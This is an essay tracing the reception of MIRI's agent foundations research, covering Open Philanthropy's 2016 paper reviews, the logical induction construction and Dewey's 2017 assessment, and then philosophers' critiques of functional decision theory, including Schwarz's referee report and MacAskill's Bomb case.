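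The outside reviewer knew of no earlier system that could do this to any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the reviewer guesses that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, because it takes both advanced logic and skilled programming. Someone with both could probably finish in well under a year. The reviewer found the paper exceptionally well written, but it had no worked example of a program that updates itself, and it apparently lacked a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which such a program would need.

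The two advisers who reviewed it were less interested in it as safety research. One thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI paper he or she knew, but expected advanced AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. If the systems did rely on proofs, the adviser thought there would be easier ways to get around the problem.

Soares agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. MIRI used logic because it is the main tool mathematicians have for making exact claims about what a program will do. He added that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, the rule probably won't work well either. That is a reasonable answer if the rules of thumb in an AI system approximate some ideal method, but this was part of what the adviser doubted.

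### *Inductive Coherence*

*Inductive Coherence* describes a program that takes a mathematical statement and a number *n* and returns a probability for the statement. The program runs longer for larger *n*, and its answers gradually settle on values that obey the laws of probability. A program could do this and still give absurd answers until it found a proof, so the paper also aims for probabilities that respect logical relationships before the program has determined which statements are true. For example, once the program finds that two statements can't both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1.

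One of the outside reviewers was working on a related problem, how to make decisions with limited computing power, and thought the paper did little to solve it:

- Nobody had shown that these were the properties a real decision-maker should want.
- The program's running time was double-exponential in *n*. If that means 2 to the power 2ⁿ, it takes about 4 billion steps when *n* is 5 and 18 quintillion when *n* is 6.
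- Someone who had to stop early would probably have no way to tell how close the program was to its final answer.
- The axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute some statements, and it was unclear whether the program's final probability for one of these meant anything useful.

The reviewer had skimmed two or three other MIRI papers and reacted to them in much the same way, writing, "These are smart guys, but they have no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer said to take part of the criticism "with a huge grain of salt" and was "quite enthusiastic about the general space they were working in".

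The other outside reviewer wanted a natural example in which the program gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. Soares conceded that the lack of one was a weakness. His best example was that the program gives some probability to all of Peano arithmetic's infinitely many axioms being true together, whereas some earlier methods give this a probability of zero. He was less worried about the program's doubly exponential running time. The existing ideal theories of learning from evidence can't run on any computer, so he saw a program that could run as progress.

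A different objection, from an adviser, was that a system that fails to notice some patterns may be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is. The paper's standard, however, allows a system to be certain of something false at any given moment, as long as it would eventually correct the mistake. The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a known tendency of some trial-and-error learning programs to overestimate how good a situation is. Soares thought this research was valuable, but that machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it.

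Soares defended MIRI's choice of unconventional problems in reply to the remark about computer science sensibilities. He hoped that some deep problems might not be especially hard once somebody approached them in an unusual way. He gave this as part of the reason for having a nonprofit do the research, since such problems are "often an awkward fit for academia".

By itself, this explains why MIRI chose to work where it did but isn't evidence that academics refused the work. But MIRI had submitted *Inductive Coherence* to at least one mainstream venue, IJCAI, a major international conference on artificial intelligence. In his forecast, Soares expected reviews of the paper to resemble those from IJCAI. He expected most reviewers to say that it was well written and correct, but that they couldn't tell whether the mathematics was hard or what problem it was meant to solve. He doesn't say whether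 the conference accepted the paper.

### The online learning paper

In online learning, a branch of computer science, a program makes a series of predictions with advice from "experts", which are other prediction methods, and tries to do almost as well as the best expert. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor studied the case in which the program learns the right answers only after delays that can grow without limit. They had in mind a program that predicts the results of other programs, some of which take a very long time to finish.

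The task is impossible in general, as an outside reviewer showed with an example. If the answer to question *n* arrives e*ⁿ* steps late, only 13 answers have arrived after a million steps, too few to find out which expert to trust. The authors therefore assumed that one expert already makes the best possible predictions from the available information, and claimed to prove that their algorithm's predictions eventually become as good as that expert's.

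The same reviewer found several problems in the proof, and thought that somebody could probably fix them with considerable effort. One concerned a sequence of predictions whose length depended on how the predictions turned out. Knowing that the sequence had continued could reveal something about the results, but the proof assumed that it revealed nothing. The reviewer also said that the authors should have used the existing framework for learning from delayed feedback, which would have been enough for their purposes, instead of reinventing it in unclear notation. The reviewer listed nine earlier papers and theses on or near the subject, and asked why the authors hadn't tried the field's simplest method, which averages the experts' predictions and gives more weight to those who have done well. The reviewer also found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to use unlimited computing power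 to study a problem that comes from a lack of it.

The second outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student with enough mathematics could derive the main results in a day or two. The first had estimated that a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks, plus another month or two to write a correct proof. The second also described the setup as new and said the paper had no prior work to build on, disagreeing with the first about whether a relevant literature existed.

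Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote an erratum that confirmed two of the steps the first reviewer had questioned, and MIRI updated the paper. In his reply, Soares didn't mention another of the reviewer's objections, that the authors had proved a bound for a fixed number and then applied it to a random one.

Soares defended the unusual framework on the grounds that MIRI had a non-standard goal. It wanted a program that would watch all possible computations finish, one after another, and learn to predict whichever ones were predictable. The averaging method fails at this, and he pointed to an example in the paper. Results come in longer and longer runs, and a single flip of a fair coin decides every result in a run. After a long run of heads, the expert that always predicts heads will have an excellent record, so the averaging method will rely on it for the next run,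 although the next coin is also fair. Soares accepted that the notation was stranger than it needed to be, because "we aren't natives to this subfield", and agreed with almost everything in the second review.

He had predicted the complaint about ignoring standard simplifications, but said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect.

### The verdict and the grant

MIRI submitted the online learning paper even though Soares gave it only an 8% chance of a good outside review. He considered it and *Inductive Coherence* a single result. *Inductive Coherence* gives a way to respect logical relationships between statements, and the online learning paper gives a way to learn from patterns, such as how often 7 appears among the digits of π. MIRI was interested in the pair because the obvious methods for the two tasks were incompatible. Its researchers then looked for a way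 to combine them, which led to logical induction. Open Philanthropy's reviewers judged the papers separately. MIRI had also offered its paper on the grain of truth problem, which Soares gave at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria.

The reviewers thought the work was technically nontrivial but, apart from the proof-checking paper, unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the agenda's relevance particularly tentative. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was usually the most optimistic of the advisers.

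Open Philanthropy recommended a one-year grant of $500,000 to MIRI instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered, though it thought one could make a case for any amount from zero to $1.5 million. It gave MIRI credit for explaining early on why it might be hard to give AI systems the right goals, and thought the money would bring more people into the field. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review. The amount was similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to give strong academic researchers, but it didn't think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs. It was also worried about MIRI's limited contact with universities, and thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the subject.

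Much of the disagreement was about whether a result's difficulty was evidence of its value. The outside reviewers estimated how long a competent person would need to reproduce each result, which is a normal way to judge a theory paper. Yudkowsky had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that this was close to the opposite of the right test. He thought a solution that looked hard was a sign that MIRI's researchers were still floundering. In his view, an idea that somebody could one day use in a safe AI system would probably take three paragraphs to explain, and would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years.

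A commenter called Gregory found this sort of defence unconvincing when he discussed the review with Soares below MIRI's autumn 2016 fundraising post. He thought the comparison to a graduate student was unfair, because MIRI had submitted only a selection of its work. But he couldn't imagine a fairer hearing, because Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. If even they weren't convinced, he wrote, blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

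Soares took some of the blame. Dewey had kept asking which specific failures each line of research would prevent, and Soares had tried to answer, although MIRI didn't choose its problems that way. Halfway through the process, he read a summary by Dewey and found that they had misunderstood each other on many points.

Soares may have been right that the reviewers lacked context, and MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy in advance that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not MIRI had made progress. If he was right, the reviews are weak evidence against the research. But outsiders at the time had little evidence in its favour except MIRI's own opinion. To remedy this, Gregory suggested the usual approach of writing good papers and earning the respect of other researchers.

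### Logical induction

In September 2016 MIRI released *Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor. No outsider had reviewed the result. The paper treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 40% must be willing to buy or sell shares in it at 40 cents.

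Prices can change every day, while a slow but reliable source publishes theorems, much as mathematicians add checked proofs to a database. The reasoner tries to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

The reasoner's opponents are traders, computer programs that look at the prices each day and decide what to buy and sell. For example, buying 3 shares at 40 cents and selling 2 shares of another statement at 30 cents costs a trader 60 cents. A trader can owe shares as well as own them, and nobody knows yet which ones will pay. Its net worth therefore has a range of possible values, one for each way of labelling statements true or false that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader that pays 40 cents for a share in an unproved statement is either 40 cents down or 60 cents up until a proof settles the matter.

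A trader exploits the market if, over time, its possible net worth has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to choose its strategy on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices, produced by a program, that meets this criterion.

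The criterion forces prices to be consistent. For example, a statement φ and the statement "not not φ" must be true in exactly the same cases, so the gap between their prices must shrink towards zero. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50. One of the paper's example traders buys 0.1 shares of φ for 4 cents and sells 0.1 shares of "not not φ" for 5 cents. The two holdings cancel out whether or not φ is true, so the trader keeps 1 cent. In general, a price gap of *d* dollars earns it *d*² dollars. If the gap didn't shrink towards zero, the trader's profits would grow without limit at no risk of loss, which the criterion forbids.

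The digits of π work similarly. If the price of "this digit is a 7" stayed at 5 cents for late digits, a trader could buy one share for each digit. About one share in ten would pay $1, so the trader would gain an average of 5 cents per share. It would have to limit how many unsettled bets it held at once, because its worst possible loss on each bet counts until a proof settles it. If the price stayed well above 10 cents, a trader could profit by selling. The price should therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some efficient program can predict the digits better.

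### How the prices are constructed

"Logical Induction" also shows that a program can produce such prices. The main obstacle is that the prices must take account of what the traders will do, while the traders decide what to do by looking at the prices. A statement can even refer to its own price, as in "I am true if and only if my price is below 50 cents". This statement is true at any price below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, and false at 50 cents or more, so they should sell it. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, it would have a profitable trade at every price.

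The definition of a trader rules this out by requiring that the amounts a trader buys and sells vary continuously with the prices. A trader might buy a whole share at 49 cents, buy less and less as the price rises, do nothing at 50 cents, and sell a whole share at 51 cents. Any trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must have a price in between at which it doesn't trade. In effect, traders can see prices only with limited precision.

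The construction then works roughly as follows:

1. Make a list that includes every efficient trader.
2. Combine them into one "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day.
3. Each day, find prices at which the supertrader doesn't want to trade, and publish those.

The supertrader can't exploit these prices, and the authors show that no individual trader on the list can do so either.

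### What the criterion implies

"Logical Induction" lists 17 of the standards that philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists had proposed for reasoning about mathematics with limited time. The researchers designed their algorithm to meet only two, that a program can carry it out and that nobody can reliably make money in practice by betting against it. They prove that ten others follow from these two.

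A logical inductor's probabilities eventually settle. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at the bottom and selling at the top, earning 20 cents a share each time. The final probabilities obey all the ordinary laws of probability. A logical inductor also learns patterns faster than it can check them. If a program only ever produces outputs within a certain range, the inductor comes to expect this without running the program on every input. It never becomes certain of a statement that its axioms can't prove, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

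No method could meet all 17 standards. One of them, from the logician Haim Gaifman, is that a reasoner who checks every case of a general rule should become certain of the rule. No program can do this and also end up with consistent probabilities. Another standard is to give sensible answers to counterpossible questions, such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. "Logical Induction" describes it as unclear whether logical inductors do so. Such questions matter for decision theory because, as Soares pointed out, a program that compares cooperating with defecting will do only one of them, so it has to reason about what would follow if it did the other, which is logically impossible.

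The paper also calls its algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. Its good properties appear only in the limit, or after a time for which the paper gives only poor bounds. As with *Inductive Coherence*, someone who has to act today can't learn from the theorems how good today's probabilities are.

Logical induction therefore answers some criticisms of *Inductive Coherence* but not others. The first outside reviewer of that paper had asked why these were the right properties to want. Garrabrant and his co-authors now had a good reply, because the properties followed from a single requirement much like the one philosophers had long used to defend the laws of probability. But the reviewer's objections about speed and about when to trust an answer also applied to the new algorithm.

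### Reception and publication

Two well-known mathematics blogs, Aaronson's Shtetl-Optimized and The n-Category Café, discussed the paper soon after its release. Gregory gave this little weight because he believed the bloggers already had connections to MIRI. Soares replied that MIRI had never worked with Aaronson, but confirmed that the other blogger, Qiaochu Yuan, had been an unpaid intern there in 2013.

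In October 2016 MIRI said it was submitting "Logical Induction" to journals. In 2017 Garrabrant and colleagues presented a short version without proofs at TARK, a conference for economists, philosophers and computer scientists. They related their result to earlier academic work, including Good's and Hacking's criticisms of the probability laws and Fagin and Halpern's work on reasoning with limited resources. They called the result a partial solution and said it was still hard to see how a logical inductor arrives at a particular change in its beliefs.

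This part of MIRI's research appeared at an established academic conference within a year, but MIRI did not want to depend on academic conferences. Its staff said that a nonprofit could take on problems that the pressure to publish would discourage academics from pursuing, and that recreating that pressure would defeat the purpose. They said they planned to publish more in leading venues, and cited logical induction as work that was both useful in itself and likely to attract academic collaborators.

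### Dewey's assessment in 2017

Dewey published his own, more detailed opinion of the agenda in 2017. He focused on what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which included logical uncertainty, decision theory and programs that reason about similar programs. He agreed with MIRI that theories such as AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, and that mistakes in designing a very capable AI system could be disastrous. The best case he could make for the agenda was that designers without a good account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and that even a small one might cause a catastrophe.

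He doubted that the research would produce a usable account. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped people to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, and gave the agenda roughly a 25% chance of applying to advanced ones. He thought it more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system wouldn't need to imitate people perfectly, because even a rough idea of what they want would lead it to ask before doing anything drastic. Overall, he put the chance that the agenda would significantly help, if it reached maturity, at about 10%.

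Part of his evidence was that the agenda had few strong advocates among AI researchers, even those who took the risks of AI seriously. He accepted that some of the lack of interest was because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. But the reviewers in 2016 had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised one of them, which he wouldn't have expected if they were simply prejudiced. AI researchers had also taken up other problems that MIRI had promoted, such as how to build systems that people can correct.

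Dewey noticed that the same argument would count against MIRI's decision theory, which had few advocates among philosophers. He still thought that work was a significant advance, mainly because a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously had told him so, and he blamed its lack of support on social factors and poor communication. He had no comparable testimony for the rest of the agenda. His example shows that work can have few advocates for several reasons, and his judgement in both cases rested heavily on a handful of experts he trusted.

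Soares thought Dewey had summarized MIRI's case fairly, but changed one step. He worried about early design decisions that look minor and are hard to undo, and didn't expect every small mistake to cause a catastrophe. His example was the way the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was chosen in the early 1970s and was still causing security problems decades later. He thought a flawed design for an advanced AI would most likely not work, or would be unsafe in a way its developers could see but not fix.

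Dewey also disagreed about the precedents. He argued that AIXI had had limited influence because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He thought the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes gave better examples of basic theory that later engineers found useful. Those examples show that such theory can matter a great deal, but they are famous successes, and Dewey was asking how likely this particular theory was to become one.

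Despite his low estimate, Dewey wanted some of this research to continue because few other people were likely to do it. He thought MIRI was about the right size for the purpose and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

Gregory had made an even bet of $1,000 with the researcher Carl Shulman over whether Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be more favourable. It was, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

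## Philosophers and functional decision theory, 2017–2020

Dewey's good opinion of MIRI's decision theory rested on the views of a few philosophers he had asked. From 2017, philosophers could also judge the theory in public, because MIRI's researchers had written it up for journals under the name functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent chooses the output of its decision function that has the best consequences, counting the effects everywhere that function is computed. A philosophy journal rejected a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares setting out the theory. The *Journal of Philosophy* published another in 2020, by Soares and the academic decision theorist Benjamin Levinstein.

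### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares keep the distinction in timeless decision theory (TDT) between Newcomb's predictor, who works out how the agent will reason, and the lesion in the smoking case, which does not. They say the predictor's forecast "subjunctively depends" on the agent's decision, while the lesion doesn't.

Two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function if they both compute it, as Yudkowsky's two calculators do. If someone copies down one calculator's answer, what she writes also depends on the calculation. This dependence is causal, and Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on a shared function, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green one instead.

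Where a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) imagines changing her act and its effects, a follower of FDT imagines that the output of her decision function changes, along with everything that subjunctively depends on it. If *x* is what the agent has observed and *o* is a possible outcome, the expected value of an act *a* is:

- under evidential decision theory (EDT): EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *x*) × U(*o*)
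- under CDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*), *x*) × U(*o*)
- under FDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)) × U(*o*)

FDT(*x*) is the output of the agent's decision function when she has observed *x*. The formula differs from CDT's in two ways. First, as in TDT, the "do" sets the output of a computation instead of a physical act. Second, the observation *x* has moved inside the function because, as in updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent uses what she has seen only to identify which output she is choosing, not to rule out outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a whole policy, but they think the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

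To use the formula, the agent needs a diagram that shows what depends on the output of her decision function. Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT and assume that the agent has a correct diagram.

The problem is hard because a function's output for a given input is a matter of logic, so imagining a different output means supposing something logically impossible, which is called a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a technical difficulty. They note that mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that an FDT agent needs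 to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change.

### What FDT recommends

FDT gives the same advice as TDT in the problems that TDT covered. An agent who follows FDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, smokes in the smoking case and cooperates with her psychological twin in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares use, twins who cooperate get $1,000,000 each, and twins who defect, as CDT recommends, get $1,000 each.

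FDT differs from both CDT and EDT in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying can't do her any good, so agents who follow CDT or EDT would not pay. If they know this about themselves, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them behind. The FDT agent compares the two outputs as they look from the desert:

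- pay: 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990
- don't pay: 0.99 × −$1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent who follows functional decision theory pays the driver even when she is already safe. She also leaves the $1,000 behind in the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, even though she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the two problems as the same. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to how the stories are told, since one involves visible money and the other involves betraying someone who saved your life.

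In their blackmail case, someone has written a program that will publish a secret, costing both her and the agent $1,000,000. Once the program is running, it will stop only if the agent sends $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent who follows CDT or EDT pays, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000, and this makes her a good target. The FDT agent considers what would happen on average if her decision function said "refuse". If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, and paying always costs $1,000. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand and the knowledge that the prediction was wrong. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an error rate at which she pays, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

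Their main argument for the theory is that it makes people better off. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, one where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. But they can't define fairness exactly. If someone punishes everybody who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent, that agent always loses, while a follower of CDT might win. This seems unfair to the FDT agent, even though her punishment depends only on what she does.

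### Schwarz's referee report

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal that he doesn't name. It had already been through one round of revisions and still had serious problems. He recommended letting the authors resubmit after major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper, which he thought understandable. He doesn't normally publish his reports, but he published this one because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory was struggling to gain acceptance in academic philosophy.

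Schwarz wrote that a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, be correctly positioned in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He thought the paper met only the first of these standards.

One of Schwarz's complaints was that the authors kept changing what the agent is meant to imagine. In some places they ask what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. In others they ask what would happen if the agent took one box, and claim that she would find a million in it. But if she can see that the box is empty, it is true in ordinary English that she would get an empty box if she took only that one, whatever people like her win on average. The second reading also fails in the blackmail case. Refusing is supposed to be good because the agent would then probably not face blackmail, so she would be judging refusal by imagining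 situations in which she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz advised the authors to drop the second reading.

Schwarz also worried that they said too little about counterpossibles. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. If the FDT agent reasons this way, supposing that FDT recommends two boxes implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. If she tries to avoid this, her probabilities will probably violate the ordinary laws, because she treats the supposition as true while remaining certain of basic arithmetical facts that imply it is false. Schwarz also asked whether supposing a different answer to one problem leaves FDT's answers to other problems unchanged. If it doesn't, FDT might recommend an act because a different act would be useful in a different problem.

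The problem with the agent's probabilities also affected Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a representation theorem by James Joyce covers FDT as well as CDT. Schwarz didn't think a new decision theory needed a representation theorem, although he would have liked one. Joyce's theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes an act, and that the act is certain under that supposition. FDT seems to violate both conditions. In the blackmail case, for example, supposing that FDT recommends refusing doesn't make refusing certain, because the agent will probably never get the chance to refuse.

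Schwarz also objected to the claim that FDT agents "win". Followers of EDT can say that in a fair problem the outcome depends evidentially on the act, and by that standard EDT often does better. Followers of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz could find a reading of the claim on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thought that reading was tailored to FDT.

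Schwarz's remaining complaints were about how Yudkowsky and Soares treated other people's work. They left out Fisher and Gauthier, whose theories closely resemble FDT, and wrote as if philosophers agreed that CDT and EDT give wrong answers in well-known cases, when defenders of each theory deny it. They also claimed that CDT asks the agent to imagine her body taking one box while her decision function outputs "two boxes". Schwarz replied that a causal theorist imagines the function outputting "one box" too, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had ignored almost every detailed formulation of CDT except Pearl's.

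Schwarz wrote that the journal had rejected the paper "not because Yudkowsky and Soares are outsiders", but mainly because the presentation was not nearly as clear and accurate as it could have been, and that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He can speak only for his own report, and editors may have reasons they don't share with referees. But several of his complaints apply to the version that MIRI made public, which claims Joyce's theorem for FDT and cites a 1994 article by Gauthier but not *Morals by Agreement* or Fisher. More rounds of revision could have fixed these faults, and Schwarz thought the paper could probably have been published in the end, but revision could not have supplied an account of counterpossibles, because nobody had one.

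### Why Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong

Schwarz says that he rarely finds the arguments in published papers convincing, so his disagreement with FDT was no reason to reject the paper. He argues against FDT separately, with the example of someone who can protect a secret that would ruin her by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, since she is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

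He also describes a case where FDT agents seem to do worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he has a much worse life than a follower of CDT would.

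Schwarz grants that an agent who refuses blackmail and cooperates with her twin often does better, but he thinks the way to get this behaviour is to give her different goals. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the two prisoners get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will want to minimise their combined years in prison. If her twin stays silent, the total is 2 years if she also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is never worse, so CDT recommends it. Similarly, a proud person may prefer ruin to giving in to a blackmailer.

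A defender of FDT on LessWrong argued that the person holding the letter can't assume she is real. She might be the version of herself that the blackmailer is imagining, in which case her refusal prevents the blackmail. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that he saw no argument that this possibility should matter to rational choice. He would judge a theory by how well it does across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, whereas defenders of FDT count how often each kind of agent ends up facing each problem. Schwarz conceded that he couldn't prove his test was better.

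### The Bomb case

In 2019 William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an informal note on LessWrong. He tried to explain why academic decision theorists didn't take FDT seriously when many people on LessWrong did. Carl Shulman had suggested that he write something quick about the disagreement. MacAskill described himself as "not much of a decision theorist".

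In his best-known example, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Long ago, a predictor simulated her to see which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is wrong once in 10²⁴ times, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right and the bomb is therefore in Left. The predictor is dead, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice can't affect anybody's future behaviour.

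The choice is easy if judged as an act, because taking Left means a horrible death and taking Right costs $100. CDT and EDT both recommend Right.

FDT recommends Left. Suppose the agent's policy is to take Left even when she finds the bomb and the note. The simulation will almost certainly have done the same, so there will be no bomb and she will pay nothing. She burns to death only if the predictor makes a mistake, which is a one in 10²⁴ chance. If her policy is to take Right, she pays $100 almost every time. When burning to death is as bad as losing *B* dollars, the policies cost:

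- Left: *B* ÷ 10²⁴
- Right: about $100

Taking Left is the better policy unless *B* is more than $10²⁶, about a trillion times the world's annual economic output. Even an FDT agent would take Right if it thought burning to death was worse than that.

MacAskill objects that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, a person who knows for certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her should do whatever brings her the most. He regards this as a basic constraint on any decision theory.

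Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied in the comments on MacAskill's note. He compared the complaint to a gambler taking a bet at excellent odds, losing, and then calling the bet irrational because he now knows how the dice fell. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, compared it to calling plane crash victims stupid for boarding a plane that was going to crash.

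The MIRI employee also gave an example, much like counterfactual mugging, in which following Guaranteed Payoffs costs money. A good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin at two-to-one odds but pays out only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent who would pay gains an average of 50 cents per dollar staked, while one who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs never wins anything. Another commenter noted that, under the principle, Parfit's hitchhiker should also refuse to pay the driver. These are good reasons to doubt that Guaranteed Payoffs is as basic as MacAskill thinks, but he is right that agents who keep to their policies gain nothing by paying when the time comes.

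Another commenter pointed out that the example is ambiguous because MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty Left box, the real agent can adopt a policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb. The simulated agent then takes Left, and the real agent pays $100 only when the predictor makes a mistake. On this reading, UDT, the older theory the commenter used, gives the same recommendation as MacAskill.

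If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation. A person who cares only about herself could then reason that taking Left makes no difference to her if she is the simulation and will kill her if she is real, so she should take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it evaluates whole histories of the world without specifying which person in them is "me". The commenter thought this was a problem for UDT as a theory for humans, but not for designers of AI systems, who have no reason to build in that kind of selfishness.

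Another commenter argued that Left seems shocking because the bomb is vivid and people are bad at weighing tiny chances of terrible outcomes, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The fine makes Left less shocking, but the agent still pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100, so the conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs remains.

### When two processes run the same algorithm

MacAskill also thought FDT would often fail to recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and base her forecast on the agent's nationality without simulating anybody. Nothing in this method resembles the agent's reasoning, so FDT seems to treat the forecast as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. But MacAskill thought the case for taking one box did not depend on how the predictor worked.

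Several commenters replied that taking both boxes is correct. An English agent who takes one box is still English, so the predictor will have left the opaque box empty. Demski agreed that FDT would probably recommend two boxes more often than people want, but treated this as a requirement for a future account of counterpossibles. He also thought that a group's habits might depend a little on the agent's own reasoning. If 10% of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they heard as children, a Scot who does so for the same reason might think of her choice as settling theirs. MacAskill saw the lack of an account of counterpossibles as the real problem. Without one, he argued, nobody could work out what FDT recommends even in its main examples, so he called FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

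He doubted that such an account could exist, because he thought there was no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running. He imagined two calculators that are identical except that the second, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the second calculator works out the negative of each answer. If the foreign convention is to write negative numbers without a sign and positive ones with it, the two are doing the same sums. Which of these is true depends on how the signs are interpreted, so whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm also depends on an interpretation. And if some process in the US economy happens to match FDT under a permissive interpretation, an agent who imagines a different output must also imagine a different economy.

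One commenter answered that the calculators' algorithms have the same structure, which is all the agent needs, and that she can ignore differences of notation just as she ignores the calculators' weight. Demski argued that other subjects also depend on facts about algorithms. For example, anyone who thinks that being conscious is a matter of running the right computation has to believe that there is a fact about which computation a brain is running. This argument helps only people who hold that view of the mind. Demski agreed that the example of the economy was one of the main obstacles to a satisfactory account.

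MacAskill raised the related objection that FDT's advice changes abruptly. If a lesion fills the box, FDT recommends taking two boxes, but if an agent looks at the lesion and then fills the box, FDT seems to recommend taking one. Between these extremes is a long series of cases in which the agent understands slightly more each time, and somewhere in the series the advice must flip. Others replied convincingly that under any theory, a tiny change in a hotel's price can tip a traveller from one hotel to another.

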